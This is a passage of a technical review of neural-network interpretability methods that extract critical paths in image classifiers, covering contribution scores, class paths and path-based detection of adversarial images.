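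Random starting values for the gates can activate $b_2$ before the search begins. If both gates are uniformly random between 0 and 1, this happens in one start out of four. The problem is worse in deep networks, because random gates average 0.5, which over VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers would shrink the signal to about 1/8,000 of its original size. The search then starts from a network whose output barely depends on the image, and it has to build a route to the right answer with little to favour the one the full network used.

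Wang and colleagues didn't discuss why they started their gates at 1. According to Khakzar and colleagues, this choice explains why the 2018 paths looked meaningful. The random start therefore tests the objective, fairly harshly, more than it tests the method as Wang and colleagues ran it.

### Images generated from each path

Counting dead units doesn't show what the remaining units respond to. To investigate this, Khakzar and colleagues used "pathway decoding", in which they froze the weights, restricted the network to one path, and adjusted the pixels of an artificial image to maximise the response. This kind of optimisation easily produces meaningless patterns, so they used standard techniques that favour natural-looking images.

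Khakzar and colleagues illustrate the results with a photograph of figs. With the full network, the optimisation produced an image with features typical of the "fig" class. When they restricted the network to the units that the photograph had activated, it produced something close to the photograph. With only 2% of the units left, paths chosen by contribution scores, the remedy they propose, still produced the photograph's figs. The pruning-based paths produced something like noise, except for Distillation Guided Routing with gates starting at 1.

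In a second test, on a photograph of a bird, they took each path's top-ranked neuron in the final convolutional layer and used the full network to generate an image for it. The top neuron by contribution score responds to the bird's eye. The one from Distillation Guided Routing starting at 1 was related to feathers, and those from the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the bird.

These images agree with the counts, but they are illustrations judged by eye. The first test also isn't independent of the criterion under dispute. The set of units a photograph activates carries a lot of information about that photograph, as the near-reconstruction shows, so a path made only of those units has an advantage in that test. Noise could mean that the path encodes nothing about the figs, or that the optimisation had too little signal in such a small network.

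### What remains of the 2018 findings

The objection weakens the results of Wang and colleagues but doesn't overturn them. Their method starts the gates at 1, which keeps the search close to the original activations, and its dead-unit count and generated images are much more like those of the contribution-based methods than those of the pathological algorithm. Units that became active only after pruning also can't explain the removal experiment, in which the full network lost much of its accuracy when a few critical channels were switched off. A channel that is dead in the full network already outputs zero, so switching it off has no effect, and the loss of accuracy must have come from switching off active channels.

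We can no longer infer that a small subnetwork is the route the prediction took just because it gives the same prediction. The objective permits other routes, and the method mostly avoids them because of a starting value. The 8% isn't necessarily negligible either. Khakzar and colleagues counted the units that pruning activated but didn't measure how much of the output passed through them, and a few units in a late layer could contribute a lot. Switching off only the units that pruning activated, and checking whether the subnetwork still gives the same prediction, would help show whether the prediction depends on them.

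### Whether a woken unit is always an artefact

A unit that activates only after pruning can still help explain how the network responds to damage. Deleting $a_2$ from the full four-unit network leaves the output at 1, because $b_2$ activates and replaces the lost signal. But including $b_2$ in an explanation of the undamaged run would be misleading, since it was inactive then.

A similar dispute about language models concerns activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that patching can produce the expected change through a dormant pathway, and called this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network copies its input to its output using three hidden units. The first holds the input but has no effect on the output, the second is dormant and stays at zero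 in every normal run, and the third carries the input to the output. Patching a combination of the first two changes the output exactly as replacing the input would.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the proposed test for illusions also flags the third unit, the one that carries the input, and classifies 80% of its effect as illusory. In their view, a dormant pathway that responds to an intervention is evidence of latent causal structure in the network.

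Woken units in a convolutional network are easier to judge, because the original network's activations show whether a unit was active for the image, without the need for a disputed test. Unlike the toy network's second unit, a unit that is inactive for one photograph may well be active for others, as $b_2$ is when $x_1$ is large. Pruning that wakes such a unit makes a working part of the network respond to an image that did not originally activate it.

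In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push a network into internal states it doesn't normally reach. They argue that the harm depends on the claim being made. By that standard, units that become active only after pruning are no problem for the claim that a subnetwork is sufficient to produce an output, but they are a serious problem for the claim that it explains how the full network produced that output.

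An optimiser can also create effects that the network doesn't produce by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a method that learns which part of a language model's state to patch. In one small model, patching a single learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across their tests, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. The objective in Distillation Guided Routing is already to match the full network's output, so it doesn't reward this kind of overshoot, but it still doesn't determine which units produce that output.

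The most direct safeguard is for the search to exclude units that the original image didn't activate. Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for explanations made of pixels. Without a safeguard, their optimisation could find "evidence" for a limousine in a photograph that VGG-16 classified as an agama lizard. When they allowed a neuron to become active only if the original image had activated it, the optimisation could no longer produce the limousine. The same rule would exclude $b_2$ from the four-unit example. It wouldn't guarantee that the remaining units keep their original activations, since removing an inhibitor can make an already active unit respond more strongly.

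## Ranking units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues proposed a simpler way to keep dead units out of a path. They score every unit of the full network by its contribution to the output and keep the highest-scoring share, rather than searching for a set of units that reproduces the output. Any unit that the image left inactive scores zero.

### Four contribution scores

The most direct score is the marginal contribution, which is the change in the output when one unit is switched off:

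$$c_j = \big|f(x) - f(x;\, a_j \leftarrow 0)\big|$$

Here $a_j$ is the unit's activation and $f$ is a single number, normally the logit of the predicted class. Measuring the contributions exactly takes one extra run of the network per unit, or 4,224 runs for the channels of VGG-16.

A Taylor approximation avoids these runs by assuming that the output would keep changing at its current rate as the activation fell to zero. This is the activation-times-gradient estimate that Liu and colleagues used for datapaths, here without its sign:

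$$c_j \approx \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

This score remains in use for convolutional networks. *REACH* (2026), which compresses a network for estimating radio channels between vehicles, uses it to rank the 256 filters in each residual block. It averages the absolute values of a filter's scores over all positions and examples, so positive and negative positions don't cancel. *REACH* takes the activations before the shortcut is added, which keeps the shortcut's signal out of the score.

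Both scores measure a unit's value only when every other unit is present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages its value over every possible set of companions in the same layer:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \subseteq U \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(C \cup \{j\}) - f(C)\big)$$

$U$ is the set of the layer's $n$ units, and $f(C)$ is the output when only the units in $C$ are on in that layer. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $C$ come before unit $j$ in a random ordering. In a layer of 512 channels, there are $2^{511}$ possible sets $C$ for each channel, about $7 \times 10^{153}$, so nobody can compute this exactly for a real network.

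Khakzar and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which correspond to a continuous version of the Shapley value:

$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales all the layer's activations $a$ together, from zero up to their actual values, and the integral averages the gradient over that range. They approximate the integral with 50 steps, whereas the Taylor score takes a single pass.

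A unit's score also depends on the value that replaces its activation when it is switched off. Khakzar and colleagues use zero, while *Sparse but Not Simpler* uses the unit's mean activation $\bar{a}_j$, which gives the score $|(a_j - \bar{a}_j)\,\partial f/\partial a_j|$. With the mean as the replacement, a unit whose activation equals its mean scores zero however much the prediction depends on it, and a unit with zero activation on the given input can score above zero.

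### The scores on the four-unit network

The earlier four-unit network is small enough to compute every score exactly. With both inputs at 1, its output of 1 came entirely through $a_2$ and $b_1$, while $b_2$ was dead.

| Unit | Exact removal | Taylor | Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

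The dead unit scores zero in every column. The Taylor and integrated-gradient formulas give zero because they contain the factor $a_j$, which is zero for this unit. Khakzar and colleagues prove the same result for the Shapley value. Setting an activation that is already zero to zero doesn't change the next layer's inputs, whichever other units are on, so every difference in the Shapley sum is zero.

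Exact removal misses $a_2$ because $b_2$ becomes active and replaces the lost signal. The Taylor score approximates the effect of removal using only the slope in the undamaged network, so the replacement does not affect it. It therefore selects the route that the signal actually took, which makes it better than exact removal for this purpose.

The Shapley value has a different problem because it can give a live unit credit for a signal that would have to pass through a dead one, even when dead units score zero. Here $a_1$ gets half the credit because $a_1$ without $a_2$ would also have produced an output of 1, by activating the dead unit $b_2$.

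The Taylor and integrated-gradient columns agree because the example has no biases. Without biases, scaling a whole layer switches no later unit on or off, so the gradient is the same at all 50 steps and the result equals activation times gradient. In real networks, biases make the two scores differ. The two kinds of path that Khakzar and colleagues extracted from VGG-16 overlapped more towards the final layers, as one would expect, since fewer biases follow those layers. Their Taylor score also ignores the sign of a unit's contribution, so it can select a unit that strongly opposes the predicted class, while integrated gradients would rank that unit last.

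Different scores seem to agree most on the highest-ranked units. In a language model, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that integrated gradients and a one-pass relevance score shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. Two versions of the relevance score that handle later layers differently shared 42 of their top 50, but only 356 of their top 1,024. A path that keeps 10% of a large network includes many lower-ranked units, where the choice of score matters.

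### Comparing scores from different layers

Khakzar and colleagues rank all the units of the network in one list. They justify this by a property of integrated gradients called completeness, which means that the scores in any layer add up to a known total:

$$\sum_{j} c_j = f(x) - f(a \leftarrow 0)$$

The right-hand side is the output minus what it would be if the whole layer were zero. A score of 2 therefore means two units of logit in any layer. Marginal contributions are comparable by definition, since each one is a change in the same output.

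Measuring scores in the same unit doesn't make them comparable across layers, however. If two layers have similar totals, the one with fewer units has higher scores on average. VGG-16 has about 3.2 million neurons in its first convolutional layer and 100,352 in its last, so with similar totals, an average neuron in the last layer would score about 32 times as high as one in the first. The bias is reversed for whole channels, because the first layer has 64 and the last has 512. A single cut-off for all layers could therefore leave some with very few units.

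### Making the path linear

A ranking doesn't show which parts of the image the selected units respond to. To find out, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every unit outside the path at its original activation. The network still gives the same output on the original image, but if the image changes, only the units on the path respond.

They prove that the frozen network is linear in a small ball around the image. A ReLU network bends only where a unit switches on or off. For a unit with input $z_j$ before its ReLU, the distance from the image to the switching point is $|z_j|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z_j$. The radius of the ball is the smallest of these distances:

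$$\epsilon = \min_{j \in \text{path}} \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2}$$

Every unit on the path has a nonzero score, so it is active and its $z_j$ is positive. The smallest of finitely many positive distances is positive, which completes the proof.

In the four-unit network, the path through $a_2$ and $b_1$ has a radius of 1. The full network is already linear within a radius of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, where $b_2$ would switch on. A ReLU network is typically linear in some ball around any image, the exception being when some unit's input is exactly zero, so the proof rules out only a rare case. The size of the ball matters more in practice, and the proof gives no minimum for it.

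The "pathway gradient" is the gradient of the frozen network's output with respect to the pixels, displayed as a heat map. An earlier method, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), removed the neurons that contributed least for an image and took the gradient of the remaining network. Freezing has the advantage that it can't activate a dead unit. However, the heat map then describes the path while the rest of the network still supplies its original signals, rather than a subnetwork running alone.

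Khakzar and colleagues also explain why scoring units might produce better heat maps than scoring pixels. Removing one pixel from an object would hardly change the output of even a perfect classifier, because the neighbouring pixels carry the same information. A unit responds to a group of related pixels, so its score reflects the group.

### What the pixel tests measure

Three tests assess the heat maps. The first removes the lowest-scoring pixels and measures how much the full network's output changes. The second removes the highest-scoring pixels, retrains the network on the resulting images, and measures its accuracy. Both results are areas under a curve, and lower is better. All the figures for ImageNet and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, are for ResNet-50 with 30% of the units on the path.

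| Heat map | Pixel removal, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| pathway gradient, Taylor | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| pathway gradient, integrated | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| pathway gradient, integrated and smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

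The third test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the heat map changes. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. The pathway gradient passed this test on 1,000 ImageNet images, while guided backpropagation, an older method, produced similar maps before and after the weights were replaced.

These results show that the pathway gradient finds pixels that matter and depends on the trained weights. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the results also validate the choice of units, but this is less convincing because Grad-CAM does about as well without selecting a path, and smoothing the map improves the CIFAR-10 score by 0.05 without changing the path. Keeping the method fixed and varying only the path, for instance by using random active units, would give better evidence. They didn't apply the pathway gradient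 to pruning-based paths, arguing that this would be senseless because those paths lack critical information, but doing so could have tested that claim.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that a heat map can score well on a pixel test without reflecting the computation behind the original prediction. Their test restores pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the prediction returns. Optimising heat maps directly for this test gave the highest scores of all the methods compared. They then identified the channels that supported the original prediction by switching off channels in the last feature block one at a time, most damaging first, until the predicted class had lost half its probability. With those channels off, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their test score, so the restored pixels were evidently producing the prediction through other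 channels.

Such maps are an extreme case because the optimiser was free to exploit the test, and the pathway gradient doesn't use one. But they show that a good pixel score isn't sufficient evidence about a path. Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its original value. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were originally inactive, much like the rule Wagner and colleagues used in 2019.

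### Relevance with a cumulative threshold

A fixed share assumes that every prediction needs the same number of units. *NPC* lets the number vary by image and by layer. It scores units by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the predicted class's logit and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

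$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\, w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j\, w_{jk}}\; R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the later layer, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$. The division conserves relevance, so each layer's total equals the logit. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives exactly the signed product of activation and gradient, so the threshold is the main novelty for selecting a path.

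In each layer, *NPC* keeps the units with the highest positive relevance, adding them in descending order until their total relevance exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the logit. Suppose the logit is 10 and a layer's relevances are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the total has to exceed 7, so the first two units are enough (5 + 3 = 8). With $\alpha = 1$, the total has to exceed 10, so *NPC* keeps all four positive units.

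On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, setting $\alpha = 0.8$ kept an average of 13.3% of the units per layer. Switching off these units changed every prediction, while switching off all the others changed only 1.5% of them. The selected units were therefore jointly necessary and, for almost every image, sufficient to keep the top class.

The results were less clear for a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, where $\alpha = 0.7$ kept 41.1% of the units and switching off the rest changed 12.5% of the predictions. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 expanded the path to 65.9% of the units, but 13.2% of the predictions still changed. A path can hold most of the relevance in every layer and still fail to reproduce the full network's prediction when run alone, because relevance describes how the signal divided up in the full network, and removing units changes that signal.

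In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) use the same threshold to look for the source of a network's mistakes. They count how often each critical unit is active when the network is right and when it is wrong, then link the most suspicious units of successive layers into a path.

### Selecting units by information

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, select units that are informative about the prediction across many images of one class. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Starting from the output, they look in each layer for the set of units that is most informative about the units already chosen in the next:

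$$S_l = \arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Z_l^{S};\; Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

$Z_l^S$ stands for the activations of the set $S$ in layer $l$, where the complexity of $S$ is limited. Ideally, $S$ is a Markov blanket, the smallest set whose activations, once known, make the rest of the layer uninformative.

Finding these sets exactly is NP-hard, so Vu and colleagues test each layer directly against the output. They prove that the set from the layer-by-layer search would contain the blanket for the output. A limit on false selections in the direct test therefore also holds for the layer-by-layer problem.

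To set that limit, they use knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the units' activations. The copies have the same statistical relationships as the originals but add no information about the output. For each unit, the method computes an importance score for the original and subtracts the copy's score, giving a difference $W_j$. For an irrelevant unit, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative differences therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects units with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

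$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \;\le\; q$$

If 30 units are above $t$ and two are below $-t$, the estimated false share is 3/30, or 10%.

The guarantee weakens as $q$ increases. Vu and colleagues set the precision, $1 - q$, at 0.9 to 0.98 for LeNet, a small digit classifier, but at 0.4 to 0.8 for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and at 0.6 for the larger Inception-v3. At 0.4, up to 60% of the selected units could be false on average. The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, but in practice they have to estimate it. It does not limit how many relevant units the method misses.

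Ranking units by information can also select different units than ranking them by contribution. A unit that is equally active for every goldfish photograph may contribute heavily to the "goldfish" logit, but it can't explain variation within the class. In Inception-v3, NeuCEPT selected a neuron that was not among the most active for goldfish. It was active for one group of goldfish images and inactive for another, and one group showed single fish while the other showed shoals. In CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, grouping images by their critical neurons isolated 150 positive predictions of which only 36.7% were correct, compared with 60.6% for the class as a whole. Selecting neurons this way helps find different mechanisms behind the same answer, but it doesn't show that the selected neurons could produce the answer alone.

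### When units back each other up

Scores for single units can fail badly when two units do the same job. In the earlier deer example, channels A and B each add 6 to the "deer" logit, and removing both lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.02. If the output being explained is the probability, the three practical scores for each channel are very different:

| Score for A (the same for B) | Value |
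|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.002 |
| exact removal | 0.12 |
| integrated gradients | 0.49 |

The Taylor score is close to zero because the probability is already close to 1, where small changes to the logit have little effect. Pruning by this score could remove both channels, although the prediction needs one of them. Using the logit as the output fixes this example, since each channel then scores 6, but a later unit inside the network can saturate in the same way. Saturation affects integrated gradients less because they also include the gradient at lower activations. *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025), which weights neurons by importance when merging networks, describes an alternative called DeepLIFT that needs less computation because it uses a single backward pass. DeepLIFT compares each activation with a reference value, so it can give a nonzero score where the gradient is zero.

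Higher scores solve only part of the problem, because channels A and B still have equal scores and a ranking tends to keep both even if one would be enough. A pruning search tends to keep only one. Neither result shows that the two channels are interchangeable.

The experiments in *NPC* suggest how large this effect can be. In a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, switching off the whole path changed every prediction. When the path was divided into fifths by relevance, switching off the most relevant fifth changed only 9.1% of predictions, and switching off the least relevant changed 0.6%. *NPC* interprets this as evidence that all the path's neurons matter, but the result also suggests that the parts can largely compensate for one another. In the VGG-16 trained on the same images, however, switching off the most relevant fifth alone changed 97.9% of predictions.

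Testing units in groups is one way to find such backups. Vu and colleagues mention clustering highly correlated neurons and testing one representative of each cluster. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests whole clusters, in a convolutional network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in different cell types. The method arranges each layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether a cluster carries information about the measured accessibility that the rest of the layer lacks, and moves on to smaller clusters only if it does. The thresholds limit the probability of any false finding in the tree. Two duplicate units would each fail this test alone, because the other already supplies the information, but they can pass together.

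## Comparing subnetworks across images, classes and attacks

Two photographs of deer rarely have the same path, so researchers combine the paths of many photographs into a class path to describe how a network recognises deer in general. They have also compared paths to explain why a network confuses two classes, to detect manipulated images, and to look for errors that ordinary tests miss.

### Combining the paths of many images

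There are four simple ways to combine paths. A union keeps every unit on at least one image's path, while an intersection keeps only the units on every image's path. A vote keeps the units on some minimum share of the paths, such as half. Averaging uses the scores or gates instead of the masks and keeps the units with the highest averages.

The choice of how to combine paths matters more as the number of images grows. If the images are independent, a unit that is on only 5% of paths has a 99% chance of being in the union of 100 paths, and a unit that is on 99% of paths has only a 37% chance of being in their intersection. As images are added, unions therefore gain units that matter to only a few images, and intersections shrink towards units that respond to nearly every image. A vote at 50% would usually exclude the first unit and keep the second, and the size of the resulting subnetwork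 settles as images are added. An average also settles, although a few images with extreme scores can dominate it.

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) built a class path from the union of the paths for that class's images. They traced each image's path backwards from the output for the predicted class. For each neuron on the path, they kept the fewest incoming connections that together supplied at least half of the neuron's value. In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of class path and found that the path nearly stopped growing after about 100 images, with some neurons still left out. The images of a class therefore seem to draw on a limited set of neurons.

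The usual measure of how similar two paths are is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of units they share by the number that are on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose three deer photographs have the paths {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 6}, where each number identifies a channel. Three horse photographs have the paths {1, 2, 5, 7}, {1, 2, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 7}.

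| Rule | Deer path | Horse path | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| union | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| majority vote | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 7 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| intersection | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 7 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The same six photographs give three different overlaps, and the intersection leaves no channel that is specific to deer.

If two paths of the same size have an overlap of 0.5, they have two-thirds of their units in common rather than half, because the share of each that also belongs to the other is $2J/(1+J)$. The overlap expected by chance rises with the share of units kept. Two random selections that each keep a share $p$ of a layer overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when $p$ is 10% and 0.90 when $p$ is 95%.

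In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Qiu and colleagues found that the paths of different digits overlapped by about 0.5 on average. The digit 1, which has an unusual shape, averaged about 0.35, and the digits 5 and 8 had the highest overlap, at 0.6. The researchers call this "path specialization", but it is also evidence that the digits share connections. All ten digits together used only 13.8% of the network's connections, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.07.

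Gan and colleagues measured an average overlap of 36.2% between the paths for ten ImageNet classes in AlexNet, and 61.2% between those for the CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-18. If the paths are similar in size, they share about 53% and 76% of their neurons, respectively. The difference probably comes from the images more than the architecture, because the overlap in ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 37.6%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, several of which are similar.

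Overlap can also be too low when two paths contain interchangeable channels, like the two deer-head detectors that Cao and colleagues found.

### Filters that belong to one class

Yu and colleagues described the paths of different classes as almost exclusive, which seems to conflict with these overlaps. However, they looked for class-specific filters only in the later layers of their CIFAR-10 network. They measured each filter's average activation for every class, and these averages varied more between classes in later layers. They also measured how sensitive each class's logit was to each filter by summing the absolute values of the gradient.

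The two measures largely agreed. In the first layer of the last convolutional block, the filters most active for cats were also the ones the "cat" logit was most sensitive to, and the same was true of dogs. The cat-like images Yu and colleagues generated are a third kind of evidence, but they cover only the top three filters, so they illustrate the path more than they test it.

They chose the filters for their single-class detectors by multiplying average activation by sensitivity. The detectors accepted between 95% (cats) and 100% (four classes) of the images from their own class, and wrongly accepted between 9.1% (dogs) and 12.6% (cars) of other images. Accuracy collapsed when they kept less than 10% of the filters.

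If all ten classes are equally common, these error rates mean that half of the images an average detector accepts are from the wrong class. Out of a hundred images, it accepts 9.9 of the ten that belong to its class and 9.9 of the 90 that don't. The kept filters are enough to recognise members of the class, but much of the network's ability to rule out other classes probably came from the discarded ones.

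### Splitting a network into parts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the overlap layer by layer. For each class, they learn a gate $\mu$ between 0 and 1 for every filter, using only images of that class, and keep the filters whose gates end above 0.5. Each filter adds two terms to the objective:

$$\beta \,\|\mu r\|^2 \;+\; \|r - \mu r\|^2$$

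Here $r$ is the filter's activations. The first term penalises the signal passing through the gate, and the second penalises the signal lost. A separate cross-entropy term rewards the correct class. For any active filter, the sum of the two terms shown is smallest at $\mu = 1/(1+\beta)$, whatever the filter detects. Identifying the filters that matter to the class therefore depends mainly on the cross-entropy term.

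In VGG-16, the sub-architectures of different classes overlapped by more than about 90% in the first seven layers and by less in later ones, which fits the findings of Yu and colleagues. But the overlap may be high partly because a large share of the network is kept, since random selections of 95% would produce the same figure. In ResNet-50, the overlap began to fall at the fourth layer and was lowest between the 11th and 14th. Hu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts mix information from different depths.

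Hu and colleagues' evidence that the network divides into parts is weaker. On ImageNet, the full networks had 70 to 90% accuracy on most classes, and the class-wise parts mostly scored 90 to 100%. But they tested each part only on images of its own class, so a part that always output "goldfish" would score 100% on goldfish. They acknowledge that a part can output its class regardless of the image.

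They therefore ran a second test, joining four photographs of different classes into one image and measuring how much of each part's strongest activation fell on the photograph of that part's class. In VGG-16, this hit rate began to rise at the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet-50, it peaked at the 16th layer and then fell. This is better evidence that the later filters in a part respond to the right class, although it doesn't show that they can reject the wrong ones.

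Hu and colleagues also used overlap to explain mistakes. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the subnetwork for the correct class overlapped by 78.6% on average with the one for the class the network chose by mistake, compared with 73.7% for all the others. Overlap with the mistaken class was higher in all four networks and both datasets they tried, but by only 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The subnetwork for the bulbul, a songbird, was most similar to those for three other birds. Birds that look alike would share filters and also be easy to confuse, so the overlap may only reflect how similar the classes look.

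In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) changed the network itself. Before each convolution, they added a small module that uses the incoming channels to select which filters to run for that image. They trained these modules together with the original weights. The selected filters form the image's "calculation path", and since the network doesn't run the others, this path must have produced the answer.

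The path found this way belongs to a different network from the original. The new VGG-16 was almost as accurate as the original (71.51% against 71.59%), but ResNet-18 lost about two points. Li and colleagues also trained the modules with a loss term that pushed the choice of filters in each layer to predict the image's class. When they trained a ResNet-56 without this term, keeping only the pressure to use few filters, just 0.24% of filters were active for some images and inactive for others, compared with 29% with the term. The class-specific paths are therefore mostly a result of the new training, and they can't show that an ordinary network is organised this way.

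In the new VGG-16, the paths of animals and artefacts first separated at the seventh convolutional layer, and those of different dog breeds at the ninth. Li and colleagues also covered the wheels in photographs of a car, a bicycle and a motorcycle. This switched off one filter in the 12th layer in all three cases. Two other filters switched off for the car, and these responded to different parts of its wheel.

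### Gates as a description of an image

Wang and colleagues clustered 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the gates learned for each one, without combining the gates into class paths. They did this separately for each layer of VGG-16 and compared the clusters with the true classes. The clusters matched the classes better in deeper layers under both clustering methods. Some improvement is expected, because the later layers of a classifier have to separate the classes and the gates were fitted to reproduce the network's class probabilities.

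The groupings within a class are more interesting, because the label can't explain them. For the tench, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. A third contained difficult photographs, including a rotated one.

To test such groupings, Wang and colleagues chose 100 classes at random and asked four people per class which of two groupings looked more consistent. The raters preferred the grouping based on the gates in 52% of cases and the one based on the network's ordinary activations in 22%, and saw no difference in 26%. The result was nearly even, at 38% to 35%, when the comparison was with gates from an earlier method, the Feedback Network.

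The first result shows that the gates contain visual information that people notice. It doesn't show that learning the gates was necessary, because the ordinary activations came from one late layer while the gates came from all 13 convolutional layers. A fairer comparison would have used the average activation of every channel in all 13 layers, which would have given a description the same size as the gates.

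### Detecting manipulated images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the network should predict, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do.

Wang and colleagues compared the gates of altered images with those of the originals. The gates were similar in early layers, since the pixels had barely changed, but diverged in later layers, where the altered image's gates came to resemble those of real images from the target class. This resemblance is almost inevitable because the gates have to reproduce the network's new, incorrect answer. The useful information is where the paths separate and which channels are involved. Cao and colleagues used their own datapaths to trace the misclassification of a panda as a monkey to channels that failed to detect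 the outline of an ear and others that falsely detected a monkey's face.

Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the gates of normal images from those of altered ones. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random altered image a higher score for being altered than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With one training image from each of the 1,000 classes, the AUC was between 0.879 and 0.905, and with five or ten per class it was between 0.894 and 0.919. The reported AUC of an earlier detector was 0.847.

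The detector was much less promising when the network's wrong label was similar to the correct one. An altered photograph of a tabby cat that the network labelled "car wheel" had a clearly abnormal path, but the path of one that it labelled "tiger cat" was almost indistinguishable from a normal image's. Untargeted attacks usually end in a similar class, so Wang and colleagues tested the detector only on targeted attacks with randomly assigned target classes, which are easier to detect.

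Qiu and colleagues handled both kinds of attack by comparing each image's path with the stored path of its predicted class:

$$\text{similarity in layer } l = \frac{|S^l \cap \tilde{S}^l_p|}{|S^l|}$$

$S^l$ is the set of connections on the image's path in layer $l$, and $\tilde{S}^l_p$ is the corresponding set for predicted class $p$. If nine of the ten connections on an image's path are also on the class path, the similarity is 0.9. The Jaccard overlap would be close to zero for every image, because a class path is much larger than a single image's path.

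They also trace a path from the network's second-ranked class. For an altered image, this is often the original class, so the path's similarity to that class is unusually high. The detector adds up the first similarity over the layers, subtracts the second, and flags the image if the result is too low. It learns how much weight to give each layer.

The detector's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the digit network. For most untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, it was about 0.85 for AlexNet and 0.88 for ResNet-50, but it fell to 0.82 for one attack that repeatedly changes every pixel. A targeted attack on AlexNet was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94. The detector also worked well on attack types missing from its training data.

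Qiu and colleagues reported better detection results than Wang and colleagues on most attacks, and their method extracted a path from AlexNet in 1.4 seconds instead of 106. But this doesn't show that their paths describe the computation better, because the two detectors received different inputs. Qiu's detector received a few similarity scores that already compared the image with its class, while Wang's had to learn what was normal from more than a thousand raw gate values. Gates could also be combined into class paths and used in Qiu's detector by setting a cut-off and taking the union, although Qiu and colleagues argue that gates can't be combined this way because they aren't binary.

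### Attackers who know about the detector

In all these results, the attacker tries to fool only the classifier. Gan and colleagues also tested their class-path detector against attackers who know how it works, by altering images so that the network's internal activations resembled those of a real image from another class. The detector became less accurate as the activations were matched in more layers, but it still caught these images, and the researchers concluded that it withstands such attacks.

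That test is more serious than most detectors of this kind have faced, but it covers only the attacks the designers thought of. Their attacks imitated activations, because the path involves yes-or-no choices that are hard to optimise, and they left a more direct attack on the path to future work. The result calls for caution because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had also tried to test them against informed attackers.

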